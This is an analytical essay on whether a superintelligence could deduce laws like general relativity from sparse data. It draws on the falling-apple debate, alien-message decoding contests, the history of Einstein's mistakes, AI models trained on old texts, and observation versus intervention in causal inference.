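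The prior in this example is deliberately bad, and a sensible designer would avoid it. Leike and Hutter say that an extra tendency to explore would also alleviate the problem. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) suggests Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by its current probabilities, and acts for a while as if it were true. So even an agent with unlimited computing power can do better by trying actions that it doesn't calculate to be best.

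### Three frames of a falling apple

Yudkowsky's apple is simple enough to work out. Suppose the webcam takes 30 frames a second and the reasoner can tell where the apple is to within about 1 mm. If the apple is just starting to fall in the first frame, it has dropped 5.4 mm by the second and 21.8 mm by the third. With positions y₁, y₂ and y₃, and a time τ between frames, its acceleration is

a = (y₃ − 2y₂ + y₁) / τ²

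The errors in the three positions combine to about 2.4 mm, which is √6 times the error in one of them. Dividing by τ², or 1/900 s², gives an error of 2.2 m/s², so the reasoner would estimate gravity as 9.8 ± 2.2 m/s².

This generously assumes that the reasoner knows the frame rate and the size of the apple. From the frames alone, it could see only that the apple fell about three times as far in the second interval as in the first. It also couldn't check that the acceleration was constant, because some constant acceleration fits any three positions exactly. It would need at least a fourth frame to test this.

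More video helps a lot at first. The table assumes that every acceleration from 0 to 100 m/s² seemed equally likely beforehand and that errors in different frames are independent.

| Video | Error in the acceleration (m/s²) | Bits learned about it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 frames | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| 31 frames, covering one second | 0.0045 | 12.4 |
| 100 videos of one second | 0.00045 | 15.7 |
| 1,000,000 videos of one second | 0.0000045 | 22.4 |

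Three uncompressed frames of a falling apple from an ordinary webcam hold about 66 million bits, but they provide only three or four bits of information about how fast the apple accelerates. A good reasoner could learn other things from the rest of the data, such as how light falls on a curved surface. Once it has the first second of video, doubling the number of videos adds only half a bit to what it knows about the acceleration.

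Einstein's general relativity explains gravity as the curving of space and time, while Newton's theory treats it as a force between masses. The two theories predict almost the same fall for an apple. The relative difference over a height h is roughly gh/c², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and c is the speed of light. For one metre, that is 9.8 divided by 9 × 10¹⁶, or about 1 part in 10¹⁶. The predicted positions differ by about 10⁻¹⁶ metres, less than a tenth of the width of a proton, while the camera's error is a millimetre.

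If the errors follow a bell curve, the expected evidence from one frame is about half the square of the ratio of the difference to the error, or about 7 × 10⁻²⁷ bits. Collecting one bit in favour of Einstein would take more than 10²⁶ frames, and filming them would take about ten million times the age of the universe.

So the video does not change the odds between Einstein's theory and Newton's, which depend entirely on the prior. If one theory is 20 bits shorter than the other on the chosen machine, Solomonoff's weights favour it by about a million to one.

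This doesn't strictly refute Yudkowsky. He claims only that the superintelligence would be considering general relativity, and he allows that it might find Newton's theory more probable. But a reasoner that good at mathematics could have thought of general relativity and a vast number of other theories before seeing the first frame, and watching the apple fall would give it very little reason to favor general relativity over the rest.

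### titotal's critique

In 2023 a computational physicist who blogs as titotal examined the claim at length in *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* He takes it to mean that three frames would make Newton's law of gravity highly probable, and that one frame of an apple and one of grass would make general relativity fairly probable. He acknowledges a weaker reading, in which the superintelligence merely invents the equations, but it doesn't interest him because he cares about whether the superintelligence could use the knowledge to achieve anything. He is therefore arguing against a stronger claim than the one in Yudkowsky's text, though he says readers commonly took the text that way.

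Titotal accepts that the first few images would teach a superintelligence a lot. If the apple turned slightly between two frames, for example, the pattern on its skin would shift more in some places than in others, with parts disappearing at one edge and new parts appearing at the other. The superintelligence might infer from this that the apple is a solid, three-dimensional object. But successive frames are highly correlated, and he doubts that frame 2,001 would add much to the first 2,000. He also points out that a 400-megapixel camera is no better than a toy one if both have their lens caps on.

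His main objection is underdetermination, meaning that many theories predict the downward acceleration seen in the video. The camera could be in a spaceship whose engines are running, the ground could pull on everything with a constant force, or objects could have some unseen property like electric charge. Newton's explanation requires an object outside the picture that is about 10²⁵ times as massive as anything in it. Even a reasoner that guessed such an object existed would struggle to show that gravity weakens with the square of distance. The Earth's pull changes by about 3 parts in 10 million over a one-metre fall, which is more than a thousand times too small to detect in the one-second video in the table.

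According to Newton's theory of gravity, two apples falling side by side attract each other, but on video they fall straight down and stay the same distance apart. Someone who had never heard of the Earth would probably count this against the theory.

titotal's calculation of this attraction contains a slip. He takes two apples of 0.1 kg, half a metre apart, and finds a force of about 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which is roughly right. Then he gives the acceleration as 2 × 10⁻¹² m/s² as well, forgetting to divide by the mass. The correct value is

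a = Gm / r² = (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹ × 0.1) / 0.5² ≈ 2.7 × 10⁻¹¹ m/s²

where G is the gravitational constant. That is more than ten times his figure. Alone in empty space, the apples would take a little over a day to meet, instead of the five days he gives.

The correction makes no difference to his argument. In ten seconds each apple would move about 1.3 nanometres towards the other, nearly a million times less than the camera's error. He estimates that a gentle breeze pushes on an apple with a force of 0.02 newtons, billions of times greater than the attraction. Averaging over many videos wouldn't necessarily help, because two apples close together alter the flow of air around them, which could draw them together slightly every time. Henry Cavendish did measure the attraction between two masses, but he needed specially built apparatus.

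titotal ends with a trick. Both of the pictures in his post, the apple and the grass, are computer graphics, and neither program contains Newton's gravity or Einstein's. A superintelligence that confidently deduced general relativity from them would have been wrong about the world that produced them. It might also suspect that it was living in a simulation, and in that case the simplest rule that makes apples fall would be a better guess than any deep theory.

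### The replies

Readers on LessWrong raised several objections. One argued that Newton's theory seems simpler than Einstein's only because people learn it first, and that the equations of general relativity might be about as short as Newton's to a mind used to curved geometry. titotal replied that Newton's law takes far fewer symbols, and that someone simulating an apple in a room would use neither theory, only a constant downward acceleration. The reader answered that this confuses how short a rule is with how quickly it can be computed, and that Solomonoff's weights depend only on length.

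I think the reader is right about the weights. But the machine problem makes the main question hard to settle, since one machine might have curved geometry built in and another might not. titotal's best point in this exchange is that a complicated theory was attractive to Einstein because he had to reconcile gravity with the laws of electricity and magnetism. A reasoner with three frames of an apple doesn't have that reason to favor a complicated theory.

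Other readers thought titotal had focused too much on the apple's motion. An apple wet with dew bends and scatters light, and its colours depend on the sun's temperature and the chemistry of the apple's skin. A superintelligence might work from the light towards electromagnetism, and from there to relativity. This is a fair complaint about his choice of evidence and about the calculation above, which uses only the apple's position. titotal answered that a webcam reduces light to three numbers per pixel, measured through filters whose properties the reasoner doesn't know. Different mixtures of light can produce the same three numbers, and the reasoner can't use the video to tell them apart.

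Another reply was that worlds with apples, cameras and camera operators are unusual, so the video's existence is itself evidence about the laws of physics. This would be true even if the video were computer-generated, because somebody had to make it. The argument is ingenious, but using it would require an enormous calculation to work out which possible laws allow life, and many candidates might still remain.

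Readers also disagreed about how long the full hypothesis would be. The laws of physics may be short, but to predict a video, a program also needs a description of the camera, the apple, the planet and how they are arranged. One reader thought this description would make up most of the length, so Solomonoff induction might prefer a more complicated law if it came with a simpler description of the scene. Another estimated that a few megabytes would be enough for everything. Nobody has written such a program, so both views are guesses.

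The reader who defended Einstein's simplicity declined to defend the claim about three frames of an apple. He thought it might be an overstatement, but didn't think much depended on it. That seems reasonable to me, because the broader claim, that a better reasoner could get much more out of the same data, could be true even if this one is false.

### Attempts to decode an unexplained message

People have tried smaller versions of the task in Yudkowsky's story. *Contest: An Alien Message*, posted on LessWrong in June 2022, gave readers an unexplained binary file and two weeks to describe the process that had generated it, preferably with a short program. The organiser wanted evidence on whether reasoners with limited computing power could do anything like what the story describes.

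Working together, the readers noticed that a pattern in the file repeated every 8 bytes. One of them tried reading each group of 8 bytes as a number in a standard computer format. This gave 2,095 numbers, all between about −4 and 4.2. The first few were suspiciously neat decimals, beginning with 1.3, 2.1 and −0.5.

One reader noticed that numbers were often followed by their negatives. Another saw that some were exactly half of an earlier number, and after some experimenting he found the whole rule. The rule starts with the first three numbers and works through the list in order, adding new numbers to the end. If either of the next two numbers is larger than 2, ignoring sign, it adds half of the first of the two and moves along one place. Otherwise it adds their product plus 1, then the first minus the second, then the second minus the first, and moves along two places. The first pair is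 1.3 and 2.1, and 2.1 is larger than 2, so the first number added is 0.65, half of 1.3. Later, −0.5 and 0.65 produce 0.675, −1.15 and 1.15.

Only two days after the contest began, the reader posted a program that reproduced the file exactly. The program is a few hundred characters long, about 3% of the file's size, whereas a standard compression program had shrunk the file only to 59%. Nearly all of the file was redundant, but it took people with some ingenuity to see this. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's broader claim, since the data had not changed.

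The contest is weaker evidence about physics. The file contained every number the process had produced, without noise, and the organiser later agreed that this had made the contest too easy. A webcam records only a small part of the scene in front of it. The file was also in a format that programmers use every day, which disappointed a sceptic whose doubts had helped prompt the contest, because he had been arguing about unfamiliar formats. The solvers could also test each guess against thousands of numbers, whereas someone trying to identify the law of gravity from three webcam frames has almost nothing to test a guess against.

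A harder puzzle, *Challenge: A Much More Alien Message*, soon followed. Its setter generated a file with a program of similar length that used only basic operations such as whole-number arithmetic but took nearly ten minutes to run. The setter expected nobody to solve it, and partly wanted to show that people find it very hard to infer even fairly simple programs from their output. None of the early replies contains a solution. A short program can do a lot of computation before it prints anything, and its output may then give few clues to how it started.

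In a third challenge, the sceptic disguised a photograph as a transmission from an alien sensor, using unusual number sizes, error-checking bits and added noise. A reader recovered the picture of a piece of bismuth and worked out the formula for the noise. But he recognised the data as a picture partly because he had seen pictures before, and nothing he recovered explained why bismuth crystals have the shape they do.

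*Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (Heller, 2017) describes the largest test of this kind. In April 2016 the astronomer René Heller posted a pretend message from another civilisation on social media. It had 1,902,341 bits, a little under half the size of one grid in Yudkowsky's story. The only prime factors of that number are 7, 359 and 757, which suggested seven pages of 359 by 757 pixels. The first pages marked out the page size, counted upwards and listed prime numbers, and the rest were pictures with measurements in units based on physical constants. Within about a month Heller had received more than 300 replies, 66 of them with correct answers to his questions about the senders. About half of those 66 respondents worked independently, and the others had help from public discussion.

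Heller designed his message to be understood, and he admits that a truly blind test is impossible on Earth because the solvers share so much of the sender's education. They already knew what a picture was and had access to the same physical constants. The contest file has the same problem, so all of these results are probably better than a reasoner without that background could achieve. Science News' *Here's how we could begin decoding an alien message using math* reports a more systematic method for part of the decoding, which looks for order in a string of bits to find how many dimensions the message has and how large they are.

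The last page of Heller's message gave a distance of 0.26 times that between the Earth and the Sun. Heller chose it because it is 100 times the distance to the Moon, but he had not decided what it measured in the aliens' planetary system, because he wanted to see what people would suggest. Solvers could work out the distance correctly, but however skilled they were, they could not have worked out what it measured.

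## General relativity as a test case

Puzzles that one person sets for another are limited evidence about physics. General relativity is a better test because historians can use Einstein's letters and notebooks to follow how he found it, in places almost week by week. Yudkowsky treats the theory as a triumph of thinking over gathering data. His critics reply that Einstein relied on more data than this account suggests and spent years on a wrong theory.

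### Yudkowsky's account

In *Einstein's Speed*, Yudkowsky describes Einstein asking what the laws of physics ought to be like. People in a closed room can't tell how fast the room is moving, so special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, has no absolute speed. He then tried to remove absolute acceleration too. He spent years learning the mathematics of curved spacetime, wrote down the simplest theory with the properties he wanted, and found that it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Yudkowsky says that, as far as he knows, Einstein used Mercury only to check the finished theory. He also says Einstein made no mistake that took further experiments to correct.

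Yudkowsky attributes this success to Einstein's prior. The laws physicists already knew share certain features, and Einstein expected the law of gravity to share them. That ruled out most possible theories before he considered any detailed measurements of gravity.

But the features that seem typical depend on the laws the reasoner starts from. *The Coherence Principle* (2026) proposes a prior that favours theories that fit with established ones. According to the paper, a reasoner using this prior would have strongly disfavoured general relativity if they started from the physics of 1900, but favoured it if they started from special relativity. This is a reconstruction, since Einstein made no such calculation.

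### What Einstein had to work with

Einstein started with a good deal of evidence, though little of it was recent or about gravity:

- An object's inertial mass is its resistance to being pushed, and its gravitational mass determines how strongly gravity pulls on it. Nothing in Newton's theory requires the two to be equal. By 1889 the Hungarian physicist Loránd Eötvös had found them equal to about 1 part in 20 million.
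- Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism had led Einstein to special relativity, in which no influence travels faster than light. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, so one of the two theories had to change.
- Mercury's orbit is an ellipse that slowly turns. The pull of the other planets explains most of the turning, but in 1859 the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier found that some was left over. Later astronomers put the excess at 43 arcseconds a century, where an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree.

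He also had the mathematics of curved spaces, which others had developed in the nineteenth century. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) gives a similar list of starting points and adds the Michelson–Morley experiment, which found no effect of the Earth's motion on the speed of light.

*LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump* (2026) summarises an argument by the AI researcher Zahavy, who correctly points out that no decisive experimental failure forced Einstein to replace Newton's theory. Zahavy concludes that the crucial idea came from Einstein imagining himself in a falling lift, not from compressing data. But Newton's theory conflicted seriously with special relativity, and the falling lift is a way of thinking about the equality of inertial and gravitational mass, which people had already measured.

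### The wrong turns

Einstein realized in 1907 that a person in free fall would not feel their own weight. He was already thinking about Mercury that year. In December he wrote to his friend Conrad Habicht that he hoped a relativistic theory of gravity would explain the anomaly in the planet's orbit.

In 1911 Einstein predicted that starlight passing the edge of the sun would bend by 0.83 arcseconds. The finished theory gives about 1.75. His early calculation included gravity's effect on time but left out the curvature of space, which contributes the other half.

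Einstein's next mistake set him back more. In the winter of 1912–13, working with the mathematician Marcel Grossmann, he wrote down equations very close to the final ones and then rejected them, partly because they didn't fit his expectation that space would be flat around a body like the sun. John Norton's *How Einstein Found His Field Equations* (1984) reconstructs this period from one of Einstein's notebooks.

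Einstein and Grossmann published a different theory in 1913, which historians call the *Entwurf* ("outline") theory. Its equations held only in some coordinate systems, and Einstein devised an argument, also mistaken, that no acceptable theory could have equations that held in all of them.

Einstein and his friend Michele Besso calculated how much Mercury's orbit should shift under the 1913 theory. Their first figure was over 1,800 arcseconds a century, because they had the sun's mass wrong by a factor of ten. The corrected figure was 18, less than half of the unexplained shift astronomers had observed. Einstein did not publish the result, and he kept the theory for two more years. In March 1914 he wrote to Besso that he no longer doubted it, whether or not the coming eclipse observations succeeded.

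Yudkowsky admires a later remark in the same spirit. Asked what he would have done if the 1919 eclipse observations had contradicted general relativity, Einstein said he would have felt sorry for the good Lord, because the theory was correct. Five years earlier, Einstein had been just as confident about a theory that was wrong.

In September 1915 Einstein found that the 1913 equations failed for a rotating system. He had checked this case in 1913 and made a mistake. That November he presented four papers in Berlin. He calculated 43 arcseconds for Mercury in the paper of the 18th and gave the final equations on the 25th. Three days later he explained to the physicist Arnold Sommerfeld why he had dropped the old theory. He cited its failure for the rotating system, its result of 18 arcseconds for Mercury, and a flaw in an argument that was supposed to single out its equations.

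Historians disagree about what led Einstein to the right equations. Norton thinks he went back to a mathematical requirement he had abandoned, that the equations should hold in every coordinate system. Michel Janssen and Jürgen Renn argue in *Arch and Scaffold* (2015) that he found them mainly by altering the physics of his 1913 theory. If they are right, the episode is weaker evidence that a reasoner can find laws of nature by looking for elegant mathematics. On either account, Einstein had what he needed before November 1915.

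### Which mistakes he caught by thinking

| Mistake | Made | Corrected | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the true bending of starlight | 1911 | November 1915 | The new theory, before anyone had measured the bending |
| Rejecting nearly correct equations | 1912–13 | November 1915 | Further reasoning and calculation |
| Thinking the 1913 equations worked for rotation | 1913 | September 1915 | Repeating the calculation |
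| A theory giving Mercury 18 arcseconds | 1913 | November 1915 | Old astronomical records, together with the theory's other faults |
| A universe that neither expands nor contracts | 1917 | About 1930 | New observations of galaxies |

Einstein corrected the first four without the help of any new measurement. A better reasoner with the same records could therefore have finished the theory in 1913, perhaps earlier. This is good evidence for Yudkowsky's broader claim that people miss much of what they could infer from the data they have. His statement that Einstein never needed *further* experiments is also correct up to 1915, but it omits that Einstein was confident in a wrong theory for two years and that an old measurement counted against it.

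New data could also have helped. A German expedition went to Crimea to measure the bending of starlight during the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and Russia interned its members. Clouds blocked the view of an American team near Kiev. Einstein's 1913 theory predicted the same bending as his 1911 calculation, so a good measurement would have contradicted the theory more than a year before he gave it up.

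The last mistake in the table, Einstein's assumption that the universe is static, was of another kind. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes how Einstein found in 1917 that his equations did not allow a static universe containing matter, so he added a term, the cosmological constant, to permit one. In 1929 Edwin Hubble showed that distant galaxies are moving away. Yudkowsky doesn't count the constant against Einstein because it later turned out to be real, but Einstein had added it to get a static universe, and the universe is expanding. With more thought, he could have worked out that a static universe is unstable, since the slightest disturbance would start it expanding or contracting, but he could not have worked out how fast the real one is expanding.

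### What Mercury's orbit was worth

The check against Mercury's orbit mattered because Einstein's reasoning hadn't eliminated every rival theory. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström published a simpler theory of gravity, which Einstein took seriously. It fitted special relativity and kept inertial and gravitational mass equal. It predicted that starlight would not bend, which nobody had yet tested, and that Mercury's orbit would turn by about 7 arcseconds a century in the wrong direction. Someone choosing by elegance alone in 1914 might well have picked Nordström's theory.

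General relativity predicts that each orbit turns by an extra angle of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²))

where M is the sun's mass, a is half the long axis of the orbit, and e measures how elongated it is. For Mercury this comes to 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians, and the planet goes round about 415 times a century, which adds up to 43 arcseconds. Einstein had no number in the formula that he could adjust to fit.

In his 1915 paper he gave the observed excess as 45 arcseconds, give or take 5. If the 5 is the standard deviation of a bell curve, the evidence works out as follows:

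| Rival theory | Extra turning predicted (arcseconds a century) | Bits in favour of general relativity |
|---|---|---|
| Newton, with only the known planets | 0 | 58 |
| Einstein's 1913 theory | 18 | 21 |
| Nordström's theory | −7 | 78 |
| Newton, with an adjustable correction | Anything from −100 to 100 | 4 |

The large figures are overestimates, because they assume that astronomers couldn't have made an unnoticed error. Even a 1% chance of a gross mistake would cut the 58 bits to about 10.

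The last row matters most for the argument about fixed data. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might weaken with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. He chose that figure to fit Mercury's orbit. A theory with an adjustable number can match whatever astronomers find, so Mercury could provide only about 4 bits of evidence against it. Most of the case against such theories had to come from elsewhere, including other orbits and the prior reasoning that Yudkowsky emphasises.

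### The wait for a new test

In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, Yudkowsky and Soares use general relativity to argue that waiting for tests delays progress less than people think. They say that eight years passed before the theory was tested on new data, and that the wait held up no real progress. But Einstein finished the theory in November 1915, and the eclipse that tested it came three and a half years later, on 29 May 1919. The wait is eight years only if counted from his 1911 prediction, which was wrong by a factor of two.

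It is mostly true that theorists kept developing general relativity before the 1919 eclipse observations. Karl Schwarzschild found the solution that describes the space around a star within weeks of the theory's publication, and Einstein had written about gravitational waves and cosmology by 1917. Arthur Eddington, who led one of the eclipse teams, was already convinced of the theory before the observations, but many other physicists were not.

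Yudkowsky and Soares are also wrong to say that the eclipse results agreed "precisely" with Einstein's theory. The best instrument, in Brazil, gave 1.98 arcseconds with a probable error of 0.12, and Eddington's team on the island of Príncipe got 1.61 with a probable error of 0.30. Another telescope in Brazil gave 0.93, close to the smaller predicted value, but the astronomers set that result aside because its images were out of focus. Yudkowsky had earlier been too dismissive of the measurement in *Einstein's Speed*, where he wrote that it wasn't precise enough and favoured Einstein "essentially by luck". When astronomers remeasured the plates in 1979, the blurred ones gave about 1.55.

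As a faster test, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest comparing clocks on satellites, which they say would take a civilisation with spaceflight less than a day. This seems right, because clocks in the orbit of a navigation satellite run about 38 microseconds a day faster than clocks on the ground, a difference atomic clocks can detect within hours. But getting an atomic clock into orbit took decades of engineering and many experiments.

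Their other satellite example is less accurate. They say that the first GPS satellites had two clocks, one using Einstein's theory and one not, because the designers were hedging. Neil Ashby's *Relativity in the Global Positioning System* (2003) describes how the United States launched NTS-2, a GPS test satellite, in June 1977. Some people involved doubted that the relativistic correction was needed, so the engineers built in a device that could apply it by adjusting the clock's frequency, and left it switched off. Over about 20 days the clock ran fast by 442.5 parts in 10¹², against a prediction of 446.5, and the engineers then switched the correction on.

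The engineers prepared for both answers, as Yudkowsky and Soares say. But they used a correction they could switch on, rather than a clock for each theory, and they ran a test before deciding whether to switch it on.

### Neptune, Vulcan and the unified field

Urbain Le Verrier used the same reasoning twice, and it worked only the first time. In the 1840s Uranus was known to be straying from its predicted path. Le Verrier assumed an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where that planet must be, and wrote to the Berlin Observatory. Johann Galle, an astronomer there, found Neptune within one degree of the predicted place on 23 September 1846, his first night of looking.

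Thirteen years later Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, closer to the sun than Mercury, to explain the leftover motion in Mercury's orbit. An amateur astronomer soon reported seeing it, and it was named Vulcan. Astronomers looked for it for decades, and some claimed to have found it during the eclipse of 1878, but it doesn't exist.

In 1859, Le Verrier had good reason to guess that there was unseen matter near the sun. Newton's theory was well supported, and similar reasoning had already led him to Neptune. A superintelligence with his data might also have thought of curved spacetime, but it could hardly have ruled out Vulcan, the hypothetical planet near the sun, without somebody looking for it.

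Like the astronomers who proposed the planet Vulcan, Einstein pursued an idea that failed. He spent much of his last thirty years trying to combine gravity and electromagnetism in a single theory, relying increasingly on mathematical simplicity. He tried an extra dimension of space, then a new kind of geometry, which made headlines in 1929 but which he dropped within a few years, and then other approaches. None worked. Meanwhile, experimenters were discovering new particles and nuclear forces, which his theories mostly left out.

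People who cite general relativity as proof of what thought alone can do rarely mention similar attempts that failed. Suppose 200 theorists each trust an elegant argument without testing it, and one in twenty is right. If only the ten who were right get into the history books, someone who reads those books will think the method nearly always works.

Yudkowsky himself warns that history remembers whoever reached the truth first, who tends to be someone who reasoned successfully from very little evidence, and he tells readers not to forget the cases where armchair reasoning failed. He adds that Einstein's success can't be pure chance, because there are far too many possible theories and Einstein was right several times. That is a fair reply to the claim that Einstein was merely lucky, but it doesn't tell us how often such reasoning fails, which a reasoner needs to know when deciding whether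 to skip a test.

When people ask how Einstein could have known he was right, Yudkowsky tells them not to criticise people who turn out to be right. But nobody could have applied that rule in March 1914, when Einstein was sure of the wrong theory.

### Repeating the discovery with a machine

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. According to the Asia Business Daily article *DeepMind CEO*, he would count success as a sign of artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities.

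If a system given only the records available in 1911 produced general relativity, those records would have been enough for that system. Failure would show only that the system wasn't good enough. The system would have a head start, because by 1911 Einstein had already published the equivalence principle, which links gravity and acceleration, and his first prediction of how much the Sun's gravity bends starlight. The testers would also have to ask for a theory of gravity without hinting that it involves curved spacetime.

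According to *Can AI Follow In Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev and colleagues, 2026), no existing AI system has done anything comparable to the discovery of general relativity. The paper sorts discoveries in physics into new solutions, new laws and new mathematical frameworks, and classes general relativity as a new framework. It gives examples of AI contributions for the first two groups but only a question mark for the third.

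Telling a modern model to forget what happened after 1911 isn't enough. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) examined models answering forecasting questions about events already covered in their training data. A model told to ignore that information could avoid mentioning it and still make forecasts that benefited from it.

Disguising the question doesn't work well either. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) gave a language model pairs of explanations and asked which one reinterpreted the facts in a new way, as Einstein did with equations that Lorentz had explained by the ether. The model was right 87% of the time with the real names, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, after the researchers renamed everything. It still got the relativity question right every time, because the algebra is recognisable whatever the symbols are called.

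### Models trained on old texts

The remaining option is to train a model from scratch on old texts. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), trained on 260 billion tokens, or word fragments, of English text from before 1931. The paper mentions Hassabis's question but doesn't test it, and talkie couldn't be used to test it because general relativity was already fifteen years old at the model's cutoff.

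One of their experiments suggests how far such models have to go. They took models trained on pre-1931 text, showed them some examples of Python, a modern programming language, and asked for new programs. The only correct answers were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In one success, the model turned a function that encodes a message into one that decodes it by changing a plus to a minus.

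Later knowledge also got into the training data. An earlier, smaller version of talkie learned about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and the 13-billion-parameter model learned some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Scanned pages must also be converted into text, and older programs make so many mistakes that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on their output learns only 30% as well as one trained on human transcriptions. Newer AI-based programs are more accurate but sometimes insert modern facts.

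Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, came closer to the date Hassabis had in mind. Their TypewriterLM has 7.24 billion parameters and learned from 54 billion tokens of text from 1700 to 1913. To look for leaks, they asked it about historical events on both sides of the cutoff:

| Model | Cutoff | Earlier events recalled | Later events recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 6.2% | 0.1% |
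| talkie | 1930 | 34.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 5.6% | 0.0% |

An answer counted toward these figures only if it gave both the correct year and correct information about the event. When the year was ignored, TypewriterLM recalled 20.3% of earlier events and 0.6% of later ones.

The leakage may be larger than it looks, because TypewriterLM recalls few events even from the period its training data is meant to cover. If it recalls leaked events at about the same rate as legitimate ones, its training data may cover between 1% and 3% of the later events. This estimate is rough, since the stricter figure rests on only one or two answers. That much leakage would be tolerable for most purposes, but a single stray article on relativity could spoil Hassabis's test.

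Luo and colleagues traced two leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to the way libraries date their holdings. A catalogue may list a journal under its starting date, so later volumes of a journal that began before 1913 pass the filter. Scientific journals often run for a century or more, so leaks about physics could easily enter the same way.

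A model's name is not a reliable guide to its cutoff. According to the page for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the standard version of GPT-1900 was trained on some data from after 1900. Another version, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, had extra training on physics texts from before 1905. By then Lorentz had published much of the mathematics of special relativity, so a model trained on those texts would have less left to discover.

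TypewriterLM's training text also lacks much of what Einstein read. About 98% of it comes from books in Harvard's library, only 0.13% comes from the Royal Society's scientific papers, and it is in English. Einstein published in German and learned the mathematics he needed from work in German and French. If TypewriterLM failed to find general relativity, the missing papers would be one explanation, but a more obvious one is that the model is weak. It scores 43% on an easy school science test, while a small modern model scores 77%.

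### Predicting orbits without finding gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied an earlier step, from Kepler's ellipses to Newton's law of gravity. They trained a model with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions, 20 billion tokens in all. Its predictions of a planet's next position explained more than 99.99% of the variation, including for solar systems it hadn't seen.

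The researchers then trained the model further to predict the force on each planet. It did badly, even for our own solar system. To find out what rule it was following, they used a program that searches for formulas that fit data. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none resembled Newton's. In one, the force depended only on the cosine of the cosine of a mass, so distance made no difference. When the researchers gave a comparison model the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law.

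In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) blame the set-up. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, and the model had to learn from scratch which bins were next to each other. It never fully learned this, so it couldn't work out distances. Liu and colleagues instead gave their models ordinary coordinates and added some noise during training so that small errors didn't build up.

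The outcome then depended on how many past positions the model was given. With 100, its internal activity closely tracked the shape of the planet's ellipse, as in Kepler's account. With only two, it tracked the force, as in Newton's. Two positions are enough in Newton's theory because they fix the planet's place and velocity, and the force determines the rest.

This shows that a general-purpose model can learn something like Newton's law from orbits alone. But the researchers chose two positions because they already knew Newtonian mechanics, and they found the force inside the model because they knew to look for it. The model that used ellipses also made better predictions, so accuracy alone gave no reason to prefer Newton's approach.

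The simulations make this worse because they leave out the planets' pull on one another. Vafa and colleagues ignored it for simplicity, and Liu and colleagues simulated one planet at a time. Kepler's ellipses are exactly right in these simulations, so a model can predict the orbits perfectly without learning anything more. Real planets' orbits depart slightly from ellipses, partly because the planets pull on one another. Le Verrier used such departures to predict Neptune, and Einstein explained the 43 arcseconds per century in the shift of Mercury's orbit that the other planets' pull could not account for.

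## What only intervention can show about causes

The models trained on simulated orbits could predict where a planet would go next if nothing disturbed it. Causal questions are about what would happen if something did, such as a collision that knocked the planet sideways. The planet's new path can be calculated from Newton's law but not from its old ellipse. Many causal questions cannot be answered from a record of the undisturbed system, however long the record or intelligent the reader.

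### Two lamps on a sealed machine

Suppose a sealed machine has two lamps, X and Y. Both are lit 45% of the time, both are dark 45% of the time, only X is lit 5% of the time, and only Y is lit 5% of the time.

Lamp X might flicker at random and drive lamp Y, which copies it with 90% reliability. Y might drive X in the same way. Or a hidden part might drive both, with each lamp copying it about 95% of the time. All three wirings produce the same record, so the likelihood ratio between any two of them is 1, and watching for longer doesn't help. If X always changed a moment before Y, that would rule out Y as the driver, but a hidden part could still be driving both and reaching X sooner.

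Cutting the wire leading into one lamp and powering that lamp from a battery does help. The lamp then stops responding to whatever used to drive it.

| Wiring | Lamps match when left alone | Y lit when somebody forces X on | X lit when somebody forces Y on |
|---|---|---|---|
| X drives Y | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| Y drives X | 90% | 50% | 90% |
| A hidden part drives both | 90% | 50% | 50% |

A lifetime of passive observation left the odds that X drives Y unchanged. If X does drive Y, each independent observation of Y with X forced on provides about half a bit of evidence on average, so thirteen should bring the odds to roughly 100 to 1.

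The record does narrow the answer somewhat. Both lamps are lit 45% of the time, and X is lit while Y is dark 5% of the time. Forcing X on would change nothing in either case, because X is already on. The record doesn't show what Y would do if X were forced on during the other half of the time, when X is naturally dark. So if somebody kept X on permanently, Y would be lit between 45% and 95% of the time. A superintelligence that had the same record and knew nothing about the wiring could not narrow this range further.

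### Seeing, doing and imagining

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts questions about a system into three levels, as he explains in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018). *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives them as seeing, doing and imagining:

- Seeing concerns P(y | x), the probability of y when one observes x. What does a symptom tell a doctor about the disease?
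- Doing concerns P(y | do(x)), the probability of y when somebody sets x. If I take aspirin, will my headache go away?
- Imagining concerns what would have happened under x, given that something else happened. I took aspirin and my headache went away, but would it have gone anyway?

If one sees lamp X lit, the probability that lamp Y is lit is 0.9 under every wiring, but if somebody forces X on, the probability is 0.9 or 0.5, depending on the wiring.

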